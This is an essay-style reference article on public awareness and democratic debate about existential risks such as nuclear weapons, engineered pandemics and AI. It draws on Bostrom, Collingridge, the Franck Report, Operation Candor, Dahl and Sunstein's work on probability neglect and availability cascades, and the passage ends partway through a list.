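# Public awareness and informed debate in managing long-term technological risk

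## What public awareness of existential risk means and where the idea came from

An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence are the most commonly cited examples. Since 1945, a number of scientists and writers have argued that people outside laboratories and governments should understand such dangers early enough to influence which technologies get developed. People disagree about how much the public needs to know, what it should do with the knowledge, and whether spreading it could make things worse, though hardly anyone objects to public knowledge itself.

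### The definition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard meaning. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which may be one person, a local population or the whole of humanity and its successors. Intensity is how badly the danger would affect each member of the group. People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least find ways of coping with it. A terminal harm kills them or cripples them for good. The combinations give six kinds of risk, and Bostrom supplied an example for each:

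| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom excluded a conventional world war, and even a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, because humanity as a whole could recover from either. But a world in which billions of people live on could qualify if a stable tyranny had permanently ended progress. The part of the definition about curtailed potential depends on a judgement about which futures are worth having, and many people who want to avoid extinction may not share Bostrom's judgement.

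A third dimension is probability, by which Bostrom meant the best estimate available at the time. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people running it had some reason for doubt when they had to decide. Almost nobody outside the project knew about the concern.

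### Why the first error matters so much

Societies learned to handle car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters such as Bhopal by trial and error. When something went wrong, people limited the damage, worked out the cause and changed the rules to prevent it from happening again. Bostrom pointed out that this only works if society can recover from the first disaster. If it can't, people have to foresee the danger and make the sacrifices needed to prevent it, even though no such disaster has happened before.

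Other features of existential risk make that harder. Nobody has ever witnessed an existential disaster, so people's fear of one may not match the size of the risk. Safety from such a disaster is a global public good. Everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it, so markets tend to supply too little. Most of the people who stand to lose are not yet alive. The subject also spans many disciplines and involves a lot of speculation, which may be why so few researchers had studied it by 2002. Bostrom complained that year that scholars had written more about how dung flies live than about dangers to the whole of humanity.

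Climate policy has several of these problems too, but it gets feedback from heatwaves and floods that people live through and argue about afterwards. Public understanding has a special role in managing existential risk because no one can count on a survivable catastrophe to provide similar feedback.

In section 9.1 of the paper, Bostrom concluded that more research was needed. He also called, in a single sentence, for greater public awareness "so that constructive political debate about possible countermeasures becomes possible". He treated awareness as a means to debate, but did not say how much people would have to know for that debate to be constructive.

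Two sections later he gave a different reason for wanting public involvement. He imagined a country pressing ahead with self-replicating nanotechnology that could destroy the biosphere, and argued that other states might have to stop it by force. He thought democracies would struggle to act in time unless people had already accepted the moral case for doing so. In this argument the public's role is to support a decision, whereas in section 9.1 it is to debate which decision to take. A campaign for debate, unlike a campaign for support, can succeed even if most people end up disagreeing with the campaigners.

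### Five things that go by the name of awareness

Much confusion comes from using one word for at least five states of mind:

- Having heard of a risk. Someone knows that others have raised it, and roughly what it is. This is public awareness in the strict sense.
- Believing it. Someone thinks the danger is real.
- Ranking it high. The danger beats other problems when someone votes, gives money or protests. Political scientists speak of issue priority.
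- Understanding the options. Someone knows the main courses of action, the evidence for them and the points on which experts disagree. Public argument among people who know these things is informed debate.
- Reaching a considered judgement. Someone has heard the other side's case and then made up their mind. Deliberative forums try to bring this about by giving a group of ordinary people, usually picked by lot, balanced briefings and a chance to question experts.

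A person can have one of these without another. Someone may study the options carefully and conclude that the risk is tiny, which is a considered judgement without a belief that the danger is serious. Someone else may rank a danger above all others but have no idea what anyone could do about it.

*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), a statement against nuclear war by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others, accepted that the general public knew a single hydrogen bomb could obliterate a city such as London. But the signatories thought people scarcely grasped that the danger was to themselves and their children, and so hoped that wars could continue if governments banned the new weapons. The signatories called this hope illusory because both sides would start making hydrogen bombs as soon as a war began. A hypothetical newspaper reader in London in 1955 may therefore have heard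 of the danger and believed in it, yet cared more about the quarrel with communism, favoured a remedy she had never examined, and never listened to anyone who opposed that remedy. The signatories offered no survey to show how many such readers there were.

Having heard of a risk is by far the easiest of the five to measure. The University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, an official account of the impact of Bostrom's research, cites an interview in *The Atlantic* with over half a million reads and a BBC News article with 1.2 million readers in a day. These figures show that many people opened an article about human extinction. An opinion poll, on AI for instance, can also measure belief and ranking. Finding out whether people can compare two countermeasures takes much more work.

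### Why the options have to be understood early

The argument for starting early owes much to David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his 1980 statement of the problem. In a technology's early stages, people can control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become costly and slow. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his shorter version: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

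A new technology becomes harder to control as people and institutions adjust their behaviour to it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that groups with an interest in keeping the technology grow up around it. By the time anyone can say which controls would be desirable, these groups can obstruct them.

Existential risk makes the dilemma worse. In Collingridge's late stage, change is difficult, but people are still alive to make it. If the first unmistakable sign of harm is the catastrophe itself, there is no late stage, and every useful choice must be made when the evidence is weakest. These choices are the "long-term options" that the public would have to understand: whether to build a technology at all, how fast, in what order relative to other technologies, and under whose control.

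Bostrom stressed the order in which technologies are developed. He thought that, at least in the world of 2002, probably nobody could prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. But governments and funders could still affect the timing, for example by speeding up vaccines and sensors and holding back work that would help someone make a biological weapon. They lose that choice once many groups have the dangerous technology, because stopping its further spread is then extremely hard. If Bostrom is right about commercial technologies, a public debate over whether to build or ban them is mostly about an option that does not exist, but if he is wrong, his framing rules out a ban, the most important option, before the public has considered it.

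Collingridge's dilemma gives reasons against early public involvement as well as for it. People consulted early have to judge a technology when even specialists cannot say what will happen, and a confident early verdict may be a mistake that is hard to undo. Collingridge's own remedy relied less on prediction. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted societies to keep several technical options open, prefer technologies whose errors people can correct, and reduce the dogmatism of experts. For instance, it is easier to change course with a system of many small units than with a few enormous plants.

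This demands less of the public, because citizens can ask whether a project can be reversed without knowing what harm it might cause. But an error can be corrected only if someone survives to correct it. Collingridge's advice can therefore guide the many decisions that lead up to a dangerous technology, but it cannot help after an error that leaves no survivors.

### From the atomic scientists to Bostrom

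Atomic scientists faced this problem before it had a name. In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, a committee of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago sent a warning to the US Secretary of War. *The Franck Report* (1945), named after its chairman, James Franck, described them as a few citizens aware of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They expected the secret of the bomb to last only a few years. They suggested demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, and doubted that the American public, if it knew what the weapon did, would approve of their country being the first to use it.

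Nobody could put the question to the public before the bombs fell, because the weapon and the Franck Report were both secret. According to historian Alex Wellerstein's *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (2012), the report probably first circulated widely in May 1946, nine months after Hiroshima, and even then censors had removed passages, some of them purely political.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2017) recounts that Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the Franck Report and helped to found a journal after the war. That journal, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, began in 1945 to get scientists to help shape policy and to help the public understand what the bombings meant for humanity. By the Bulletin's own account, its founders also worried that military secrecy would let leaders drift into nuclear confrontations without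 their citizens' full consent. A similar worry was behind J. Robert Oppenheimer's later call for candour. In 1947 the editors wanted a wider readership and put a clock on the cover, set at seven minutes to midnight. The Doomsday Clock conveys how alarmed its keepers are, but not what the options are.

In November 1946, Einstein's Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists set out to raise $1,000,000 to inform the public of six "statements of fact", as the Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) reported. Some were factual, including that bombs had become cheap to make and that other nations could rediscover the secret processes by themselves. The fifth was a forecast that if war broke out, atomic bombs would be used and would surely destroy civilisation. The United States went to war in Korea four years later without using them. The sixth was a policy that ruled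 out any solution except international control of atomic energy and ultimately the elimination of war. People who accepted all six would have known a good deal about the bomb but had nothing left to debate. The scientists hoped that public opinion would push President Truman into further negotiation with the Soviet Union. The effort failed, partly because the scientists disagreed among themselves, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023).

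The hydrogen bomb made nuclear war a threat to the human species, not only to cities. Russell made this case in "Man's Peril", a BBC broadcast of December 1954. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* treats the broadcast as the origin of the manifesto that he and Einstein signed and that Russell made public the following July. Its signatories ranked the loss of London, New York and Moscow among the "minor disasters" of a nuclear war, because the world might recover from it in a few centuries, whereas it could not recover from the universal death that fallout might bring. They were already drawing Bostrom's distinction between endurable and terminal harm. They also had faith in public understanding. They saw hope of averting the peril "if the peril is understood", and they invited the general public, along with the world's scientists, to subscribe to their resolution.

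While all these people were warning about a weapon that existed, the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned about molecular machines that nobody had yet built. His book *Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986) gave a chapter to the destruction they might cause. As a reviewer for Foresight International explained, he thought that competition made it impossible to slow the pace of change, so societies would have to get better at foresight and steer it. His warning came in Collingridge's early stage, when there is time to choose but very little information to guide the choice.

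*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought the subject to the readers of *Wired* magazine. Bill Joy, a well-known figure in the computer industry, feared that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. He wrote that, unlike the bomb, these technologies could lead to accidents and abuses "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups", according to a news report kept online by IATP, an agriculture and trade policy institute. If Joy was right, a public warning about engineered viruses might reach the few people able to make them, whereas warnings about hydrogen bombs had reached millions who could never build one. Bostrom already had an example when he wrote his paper. Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for mice had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated animal, and they had quickly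 published the work in the open literature.

There are now four competing positions in the field. Supporters of an informed public choice hold that the people whose future is at stake should learn the options early and have a real say in what gets built. Defenders of guardianship, the political theorist Robert Dahl's word for rule by a qualified few on behalf of everyone else, answer that experts and officials should make these decisions because most citizens will never have the knowledge required. A third group worries about information hazards, which are harms caused by the spread of true information, and argues that publicity can give dangerous ideas to people or governments who would act on them. Other critics hold that extinction warnings mislead the public, either because people come to believe them through repetition alone or because the warnings draw attention away from harms that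 are already happening.

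## The case for an informed public choice

Supporters of an informed public choice make three arguments. The first is about the right to refuse a risk, the second is about the quality of decisions, and the third is about whether a democracy can act in time. People often confuse these arguments, but it is possible to accept any one of them and reject the others.

### Three separate arguments

The argument from consent goes like this:

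1. Nobody may impose a serious risk of death on other people without giving them a say in whether to run it.
2. Anyone who builds a technology that could end civilisation imposes such a risk on everyone alive.
3. People who know nothing about a risk, or about the alternatives to it, have no real say.

Everyone alive should learn about the risk and the alternatives, and should have a say before anyone builds the technology. This holds even if the public chooses unwisely, just as a surgeon must respect a patient's refusal of an operation even when the reason is silly.

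It is unclear which risks count as "serious". Drivers impose small risks on strangers every day without asking them. An American's chance of dying on the roads is roughly one in 8,000 each year, and most people put up with it. A technology with a one in 8,000 chance per year of killing everyone would be no more dangerous to any single person than the roads are. Hardly anyone would treat the two risks alike, because the technology could leave no survivors. A rule about individual consent does not explain that difference.

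The argument that sharing the facts more widely leads to better decisions does not depend on officials owing the public a say. It holds only if a small group working in secret tends to share assumptions and so miss the same errors, a larger and more varied group with the same facts will catch some of them, and the people in charge will listen. Suppose each reader of a plan has a 5 per cent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one spots it is about 23 per cent with five readers and about 92 per cent with fifty. But fifty readers who all trained in the same place may overlook the same things, and then they are little more likely to spot the flaw than one reader. A larger group will also raise more false alarms, which someone has to sort through. The argument therefore supports variety more than numbers, and it doesn't require including the whole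 public.

The argument that an informed public helps a democracy act in time comes from Bostrom's nanotechnology scenario. Bostrom claimed that democracies would find it "difficult" to act decisively without some public support. People tend to give that support after they have seen the harm, which may be too late with an existential risk, so they have to understand the stakes beforehand. In his scenario, a coalition tries persuasion, then pressure, and attacks only if both fail, using no more force than it needs. It might afterwards compensate the people of the offending country, many of whom had no part in their leaders' decision. The same need for public support would apply to milder measures, such as a tax to pay for vaccine stockpiles.

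### The disarmament panel

People inside the American government made versions of the last two arguments in 1952 and 1953, and for some months they seemed to have won.

In April 1952 President Truman's secretary of state, Dean Acheson, appointed a panel to consider whether the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy could still achieve anything. The nuclear-history blogger johnw lists its five members in *An Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel*: Oppenheimer, the chair; Vannevar Bush, who had organised much of the country's wartime research; Allen Dulles, soon to head the CIA; and the heads of Dartmouth College and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

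Vannevar Bush suggested that the United States propose an agreement with the Soviet Union not to test hydrogen bombs. It would need no inspectors because the explosion from a test would be too big to hide. Truman's administration never made the offer. On 1 November 1952 the United States set off its first hydrogen device. The ten-megaton explosion destroyed the island of Elugelab and left an underwater crater 1,500 yards across, according to the Eisenhower Presidential Library. Three days later, Americans elected a new president without knowing that anyone had suggested a test ban. A ban might well have failed, but this kind of option disappears once someone has the technology.

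In January 1953 the panel reported that it saw no prospect of an arms agreement. It recommended instead "a policy of candor toward the American people", and at least as much candour toward Congress and responsible officials. Its members wanted Americans to know that the Soviet Union might have a thousand bombs within a few years and five thousand a few years after that, though they did not want to publish bomb designs. Past a certain point it would hardly matter who had more, because each side could do the other terrible damage. They expected a "strange stability", in which statesmen would have to decide against using the weapons "not once but every time".

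The panel also thought that candour would lead more people to think about the policy questions. Secrecy discouraged this because people who know they lack the facts tend to defer to whoever seems to have them, and the most careful people fall silent first. The panel wanted the president to explain the facts to the public, as scientists had already been doing so for more than seven years.

The panel's members knew that frightened Americans might demand an attack on the Soviet Union before it had hydrogen bombs of its own. According to NuclearPolicy101's lecture notes, *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), the panel was concerned about preventive war in any case, because either government might be tempted to strike before the other had built enough bombs for a "knockout blow".

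### Oppenheimer's essay

Oppenheimer gave a talk based on the report to the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, in February. He then published the argument as *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (Oppenheimer, 1953) in *Foreign Affairs* that July, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists ran it the same month. Secrecy rules still bound him, so he promised to reveal the nature of the arms race "without revealing anything". He guessed that the Soviet Union was about four years behind, but he thought this was little comfort because America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth. He compared the two countries to "two scorpions in a bottle", each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life.

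Oppenheimer supported the argument that openness leads to better decisions by citing several mistakes. A former president, evidently Truman, had publicly doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb, even though officials had briefed him on the evidence. Two leaders of the wartime bomb project, a distinguished scientist and the officer in overall charge, then expressed doubts too. Neither had seen the evidence, because neither still worked on these questions for the government. And a senior officer in the Air Defense Command had said that American policy was to try to protect the bombers that would retaliate, but not really to protect the country. Oppenheimer blamed such follies on secrecy so tight that even those who knew the facts had no one to discuss them with.

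These examples show how secrecy harms judgement, but all of these men were or had recently been insiders. Oppenheimer did not show that the public would have corrected their mistakes. Letting a few hundred more scientists and officials see the evidence might have been enough. He argued for telling everyone because he thought that the country drew its political strength partly from arguments between government bodies and partly from a public confident that it knew the truth. He wrote that public opinion about atomic weapons "cannot exist", because no responsible person ventures an opinion when he believes that somebody else knows the truth and he does not.

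He said the government should release what the weapons could do, roughly how many there were, how the numbers would change over the next few years, and where the enemy probably stood. Some feared that this would help the Soviet Union, but he replied that its analysts could already work most of it out from published sources, and that peace was safer if they did. He told those who feared despair or a clamour for preventive war that until Americans had "looked this tiger in the eye" they risked backing into it, though he had no evidence about how people would react.

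Oppenheimer also said that the growth of the stockpile was "not inevitable", because it would not have happened if Congress had refused the money. If the panel was right about how little elected representatives understood, Congress was paying for an arms race without knowing its size.

### How Operation Candor became Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower liked the idea. Accounts differ on who had it first. In *Operation Candor*, the newspaper columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop credited officials of the Psychological Strategy Board, a government body set up under Truman, and reported that Oppenheimer and Bush made the case before the National Security Council in the spring. By May, Eisenhower had approved the idea and asked C. D. Jackson, a former Time-Life executive, to write the opening speech.

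Eisenhower liked none of Jackson's drafts. He complained that the early versions told either too much or too little, and that they described a Soviet attack followed by an American one, "bang-bang, no hope, no way out at the end". According to johnw's *Drafting the Speech that Would Initiate Operation Candor*, he wanted a message of hope and did not want to scare the country to death. In the 22 July draft, which johnw quotes, Eisenhower was to say that the Soviet stockpile might already number in the hundreds and could pass a thousand in a few years. That was close to what the panel had asked for. But Jackson also presented the issue as one of relative American and Soviet strength, when Oppenheimer's main point was that a lead would soon matter very little.

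The rest of the campaign had moved further from the panel's idea. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Operation Candor Plan to Educate Americans About the Soviet Threat* summarises a memorandum of the same date, in which officials planned six fifteen-minute radio and television programmes on topics such as the nature of Communism, Soviet power, America's alliances and Communists at home. The proposed speakers included J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI. The president would use the last programme to ask Americans to support civil defence, buy savings bonds and give blood. By late August the plan had grown to seven speeches, according to *The Cabinet* (1953), a press report in the CIA's files. One of them, if Eisenhower agreed, would include an estimate of the Soviet bomb stockpile. According to the same report, Eisenhower believed that Americans often opposed necessary programmes because they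 did not know the facts behind them, and that they would never have allowed such hasty demobilisation after the war if someone had told them about Soviet military strength.

This argument anticipates Bostrom's capacity argument by half a century. It is a respectable reason for informing the public, but it leads to a different campaign from the panel's. The panel had hoped that more people would work on the problem, while Eisenhower's planners mostly wanted the public to support answers the government already had. Nothing in the list of topics suggests that a listener would have heard the case for a test ban or a smaller stockpile.

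Even so, the plan met a good deal of resistance inside the government:

- Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that July, objected that the name "Candor" implied that the government had not been candid before. It hadn't. He disagreed with the whole operation but would not attack it directly, according to Touran (2019), in *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War*, a reader's notes on the commission's official history.
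- George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, did not want to give people grim facts before the government could tell them what defences it would build. Eisenhower answered that a free government needs a well-informed public, according to Wikipedia's *Project Candor*.
- Some State Department officials feared that the public would demand rash remedies. The Alsops named the diplomat George Kennan as a former member of this group.
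- Others in the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted as much secrecy as possible.
- Another group of senior officials thought high taxes more dangerous than atomic bombs, and expected an informed public to demand expensive air defences. The Alsops agreed with them about the demand and thought it a reason to go ahead.

Humphrey had a point. If people hear of a danger but not of anything they could do about it, they are aware of it but lack the means to debate it. He might have concluded that the government should publish the options too.

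The opponents' most common argument, though, was that the country already knew everything except the true military secrets. The Alsops answered with a Gallup poll in which fewer than a third of respondents thought there was much risk of Soviet atomic bombs destroying their cities. They concluded that three quarters of Americans were living in "a dream of false security". The poll suggests that many people had not grasped the danger, but it doesn't show that three quarters of them were wrong, because someone in a small farming town could have correctly answered that the risk was low.

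In August the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, announced that his country had the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Charles Norberg, an adviser on the campaign, proposed using the news, as the title of the Eisenhower Foundation's *Project Candor Adviser Proposes Using Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Claims* indicates. He suggested drawing attention to American science and industry. Eisenhower had meanwhile found his message of hope, an international pool of atomic material for peaceful uses. He suggested it to Strauss in a memorandum that month, as Jackson recalled in a 1955 letter summarised in the Eisenhower Foundation's *C. D. Jackson Explains the Origins and Development*. On 8 December 1953 Eisenhower presented the idea to the United Nations in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. The planned series of broadcasts never went out.

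The Eisenhower Presidential Library credits the Atoms for Peace speech with putting the debate over nuclear technology "squarely before the public". That is partly fair, since Eisenhower did warn the world about hydrogen bombs, and civilian nuclear power became a subject that citizens could argue about. But he gave no figure for either side's stockpile, which was the main thing Oppenheimer had wanted people to know. Soviet critics also pointed out a drawback of the proposed pool of nuclear material, which was that more reactors would mean more material for bombs. American officials promised safeguards. Strauss warned that Atoms for Peace would not soon take precedence over Atoms for War.

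The government soon returned to secrecy. In March 1954 Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, spread fallout over a huge area. A general drew a diagram for the Atomic Energy Commission showing what would have happened if the bomb had gone off in Washington. The radiation in New York, more than 200 miles away, would have killed half of the people fully exposed to it. Touran notes that the commission classified the diagram and that few people besides the commissioners saw it. When Eisenhower later wanted advice on how to discuss fallout with the country, someone consulted the head of Coca-Cola, who recommended not discussing it.

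The government never carried out the plan, so nobody learned whether Americans would have panicked, called for a first strike or simply asked for better air defences. Neither supporters nor critics of candour can cite the outcome as evidence, but the episode does expose a difficulty in the capacity argument. Public understanding makes it easier for a democracy to take drastic action, and that action may be a mistake. Bostrom wanted people to accept in advance that a preemptive attack might be necessary, whereas in 1953 a public too ready to accept one was among the things advocates of candour most feared.

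### Who has the moral knowledge?

The State Department's worry about rash remedies rested on the idea that a qualified few would choose better. Robert Dahl examined this idea in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He argued that Americans had in effect already left decisions about their own survival to a small group, and that they could hardly recover control they had never had. He then asked what such guardians would have to know to deserve their power.

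He answered that guardians would need moral knowledge as well as technical knowledge. They would have to understand which ends are worth pursuing and what should be sacrificed for them, and have the virtue to pursue those ends instead of their own interests. Decisions about nuclear weapons require both kinds of knowledge. A physicist's training covers part of the technical side and gives no special insight into the moral side. Experts are therefore entitled to advise on means, but their expertise gives them no special right to decide.

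Suppose that one defence policy is certain to cause a million deaths, while another has a 1 per cent chance of causing a hundred million and otherwise causes none. The expected number of deaths is the same. Experts can estimate the 1 per cent, but whether a small chance of an enormous disaster is worse than the certainty of a smaller one is a question about values, and a general or a physicist has no better claim to answer it than any other citizen.

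An obvious objection is that moral judgement is of little use to people who have the facts wrong. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also doubts that frightened people judge risks well. Dahl did not deny that citizens knew too little, but he thought societies should look for new ways to inform them. Panels of briefed citizens are one attempt to do so. A few people may be morally wiser than the rest, but there is no agreed method for identifying them, and Dahl doubted that guardians would stay virtuous once they held unchecked power. I find the argument hard to refute, though it shows only that expertise alone does not entitle anyone to rule.

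*Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, criticized the study of existential risk because the field is small and its members are not at all representative of humanity. Cremer and Kemp called its most influential school the "techno-utopian approach" and traced it to three ideas: that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, that the best world is the one with the most total well-being, and that effects on the very distant future matter most. Relatively few people hold all three, yet these ideas help determine which dangers count as existential and which deserve money and attention. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which futures are best, and to include a much wider range of people in the discussion.

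Bostrom counted it as an existential disaster if humanity survived but never developed into "posthumanity", and he listed permanent "technological arrest" as one way this could happen. Suppose the whole world, well informed and after long debate, voted to stop at roughly today's technology and then lived contentedly for a million years. By Bostrom's definition, the voters would have chosen an existential disaster, though they might reasonably answer that they had avoided one.

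The criticism is weaker when the danger is extinction, which almost everyone opposes whatever they think of posthumanity. The field's unrepresentative membership is a reason to check its priorities, but it is not evidence that any particular warning is false.

### Whose consent?

If those who bear a risk should have a say in it, a national debate leaves out most of them. In 1953 only about 6 per cent of the world's people lived in the United States. Oppenheimer saw that people in Europe and Japan were in greater immediate danger than Americans, because they were within range of delivery methods that could not yet reach America. Yet Europeans knew little about the weapons meant to defend them. He wanted the American government to "inform and consult" its allies while keeping its freedom to act. This fell well short of requiring their consent, and it offered nothing to people in neutral countries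 or the Soviet Union. Residents of the country under attack in Bostrom's scenario would be even worse off, because they would have no part in the decision, though they might be compensated for it.

Future people can't take part in any debate, so someone has to speak for them. Whoever does becomes a kind of guardian, with all the problems Dahl identified. Philosophers also disagree about whether extinction wrongs people who never exist because of it. Collingridge's advice to keep choices reversible helps a little, because it leaves later generations some decisions of their own, but they still can't consent to a gamble that might prevent them from being born.

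Consent is a problem even among people who can vote. Suppose 60 per cent of voters accept a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies in exchange for cures for most diseases, and 40 per cent refuse. Someone who thinks flying is too risky can take the train, but the 40 per cent could not avoid this risk. If each of them had a veto, one objector could block any technology, and people dying of diseases it could have cured could object that they never consented to the delay. Under a workable version of the argument, people would therefore have a fair part in the decision, but no guarantee against facing a risk they reject. Perhaps irreversible steps would also need much more than a bare majority.

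In 1953, fallout from a test at the Nevada test site brought the downwind town of St. George, Utah, to a standstill for several hours while schools kept children indoors. Sheep farmers near Cedar City reported heavy losses after another test. They sued, and the government won. In 1982, as Touran recounts, the same judge threw out his ruling because he had concluded that the government had deceived the court, but an appeals court later reversed him. If the government had been candid, these families would have had the facts about the fallout, but a well-informed national majority, most of it living far from Utah, could still have voted for the tests.

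## The case for leaving the decisions to experts and officials

The officials who resisted candour in 1953 feared that frightened Americans would demand rash action, but they had little evidence about how people react to frightening news. Psychologists have since gathered much more, and Cass Sunstein has used it to make the fullest modern case for giving experts more power over decisions about risk.

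Even an intelligent voter can reasonably decide not to spend a month learning about pathogen research, because she would still have only one vote among millions. An official whose job is to compare hazards can look at all of them together and act on a danger before the public is worried about it, which matters for disasters that have never happened. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, which are big enough to threaten civilisation. Astronomers managed it in a little over a decade, and the public never had to settle an argument about it. It helped that the search was cheap and threatened no industry.

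### Why fear ignores the odds

Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argued that when a danger stirs strong emotions, people respond to how bad the outcome would be and pay too little attention to how likely it is. He called this probability neglect. His best evidence came from the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people to imagine taking part in an experiment that carried some chance of a bad outcome. For some the outcome was losing $20. For others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. Each person said how much they would pay to get out of it. The median answers were:

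| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People offered 18 times as much to avoid the near-certain loss of money as to avoid the unlikely one. To avoid the near-certain shock, they offered $10, less than one and a half times the $7 they offered to avoid the unlikely one, although it was 99 times as likely. The shocks were imaginary, and different people answered for the different probabilities, so nobody had to justify paying such similar amounts.

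Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk went from one in a million to one in 100,000, the average offer rose from $71 to $194 with a plain description and from $133 to $241 with a gruesome one. The proportional increase was smaller with the gruesome description, as he had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. The clearer result was that a tenfold increase in risk only about doubled what students would pay overall, a sign that people are bad at telling small probabilities apart even when they are calm.

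Better information helps less than one might hope. In a study that Sunstein cites, people responded much more strongly to nuclear waste, which made them angry, than to radon, a natural radioactive gas, even when the risk was the same. The anger had about as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk, and still nearly as much as a 2,000-fold difference after the researchers added comparisons with everyday risks. In another study, W. Kip Viscusi gave people one alarming and one reassuring account of a hazard, and they put more weight on the alarming one whether it came from industry or from government. Hearing both sides may therefore not produce a balanced judgement.

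If people can barely distinguish one chance in a million from one in 100,000 when the subject is cancer, they are unlikely to be more precise about the risk of human extinction. The same weakness can also make people too calm. In one study, 90 per cent of people who were told that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip said they would not wear a seat belt. That is one in four million, but over 40,000 trips it adds up to about one in a hundred. Similarly, a technology with a one in 10,000 chance of ending civilisation each year would have roughly a 1 per cent chance of doing so within a century, but voters might ignore the risk every year.

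Sunstein allowed that when nobody can assign a probability, people may do well to concentrate on the worst case. Astronomers can use craters and orbits to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth. There is no such record for advanced AI or for engineered pandemics that could kill everyone, and specialists' estimates of these risks differ enormously. Citizens who ignore the probability of an AI catastrophe may not be overlooking anything that experts know, and experts have much less of an advantage on these risks than they do with arsenic.

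### How a warning snowballs

Probability neglect happens inside one person's head. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explained how a whole society can become convinced of a danger without anyone checking it. They called the process an availability cascade, after the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It usually goes like this:

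1. A striking event draws attention to a danger, and a few people express alarm.
2. Others, who know little about the subject, take the alarm as evidence. Each new believer makes the belief look better supported to the next person.
3. Once alarm seems to be the normal view, people who doubt it keep quiet or pretend to agree, because dissent would make them look callous or corrupt.
4. Newspapers and broadcasters compete for the story, so frightening examples become easier to recall and reassuring ones harder to find. Some of the silent doubters lose their doubts.
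5. Politicians act. The policy and the belief may then outlast the evidence that started them, since anyone who questions them pays a price and is unlikely to change anything alone.

Activists, companies and officials who understand this can try to start a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein called them availability entrepreneurs and noted that many believe their own warnings.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside more than 21,000 tons of buried chemical waste. In 1978, after alarming newspaper stories, a resident named Lois Gibbs began organising her neighbours. The state declared a health emergency and agreed to move 239 families. In May 1980 residents held two federal environmental officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Congress soon passed the Superfund law to clean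 up abandoned waste sites, and had allocated $13.6 billion to it by 1994. Yet a panel appointed by the governor had endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, and later studies found no abnormal health trends among residents. Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had proved that the site posed a significant risk to anyone. They admitted in a footnote that by opening with a vivid story they were exploiting their readers' reliance on the availability heuristic.

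Even on their account, the residents had reason to worry. The waste was real, and tests had found low levels of carcinogens in basements. The local health department tried to calm people by giving them sheets of numbers, but didn't explain what they meant. One woman with three sick children looked at hers and started to cry. Some of the panic came from too little explanation, which supporters of informed debate could fairly cite as evidence for their view.

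A true warning can follow the same five steps as a false one, spreading through people who haven't checked it and colleagues who are afraid to disagree. Kuran and Sunstein said that cascades often do good by overcoming apathy about neglected problems. They counted growing alarm about the ozone layer among the rapid shifts in opinion, and that danger was real. So we can infer very little about whether a fear is justified from how fast it has spread. Neither the number of people who believe a warning nor the fact that most of them picked it up from one another is good evidence of whether it is true.

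Cascades can also lead people to underestimate a danger. If the first people to raise it look like fanatics, others who share their concern may hide it, and everyone else will take the silence as reassurance. Since most existential risks sound like science fiction when people first hear of them, underestimating them may be the more common error.

### Insulated experts

Kuran and Sunstein wanted to give officials some protection from sudden public demands, partly so that they could resist scares and partly so that they could work on serious risks that the public was ignoring. They proposed:

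- a committee in Congress to rank risks against one another and correct spending that was badly out of line;
- outside scientific review of the evidence behind new regulations;
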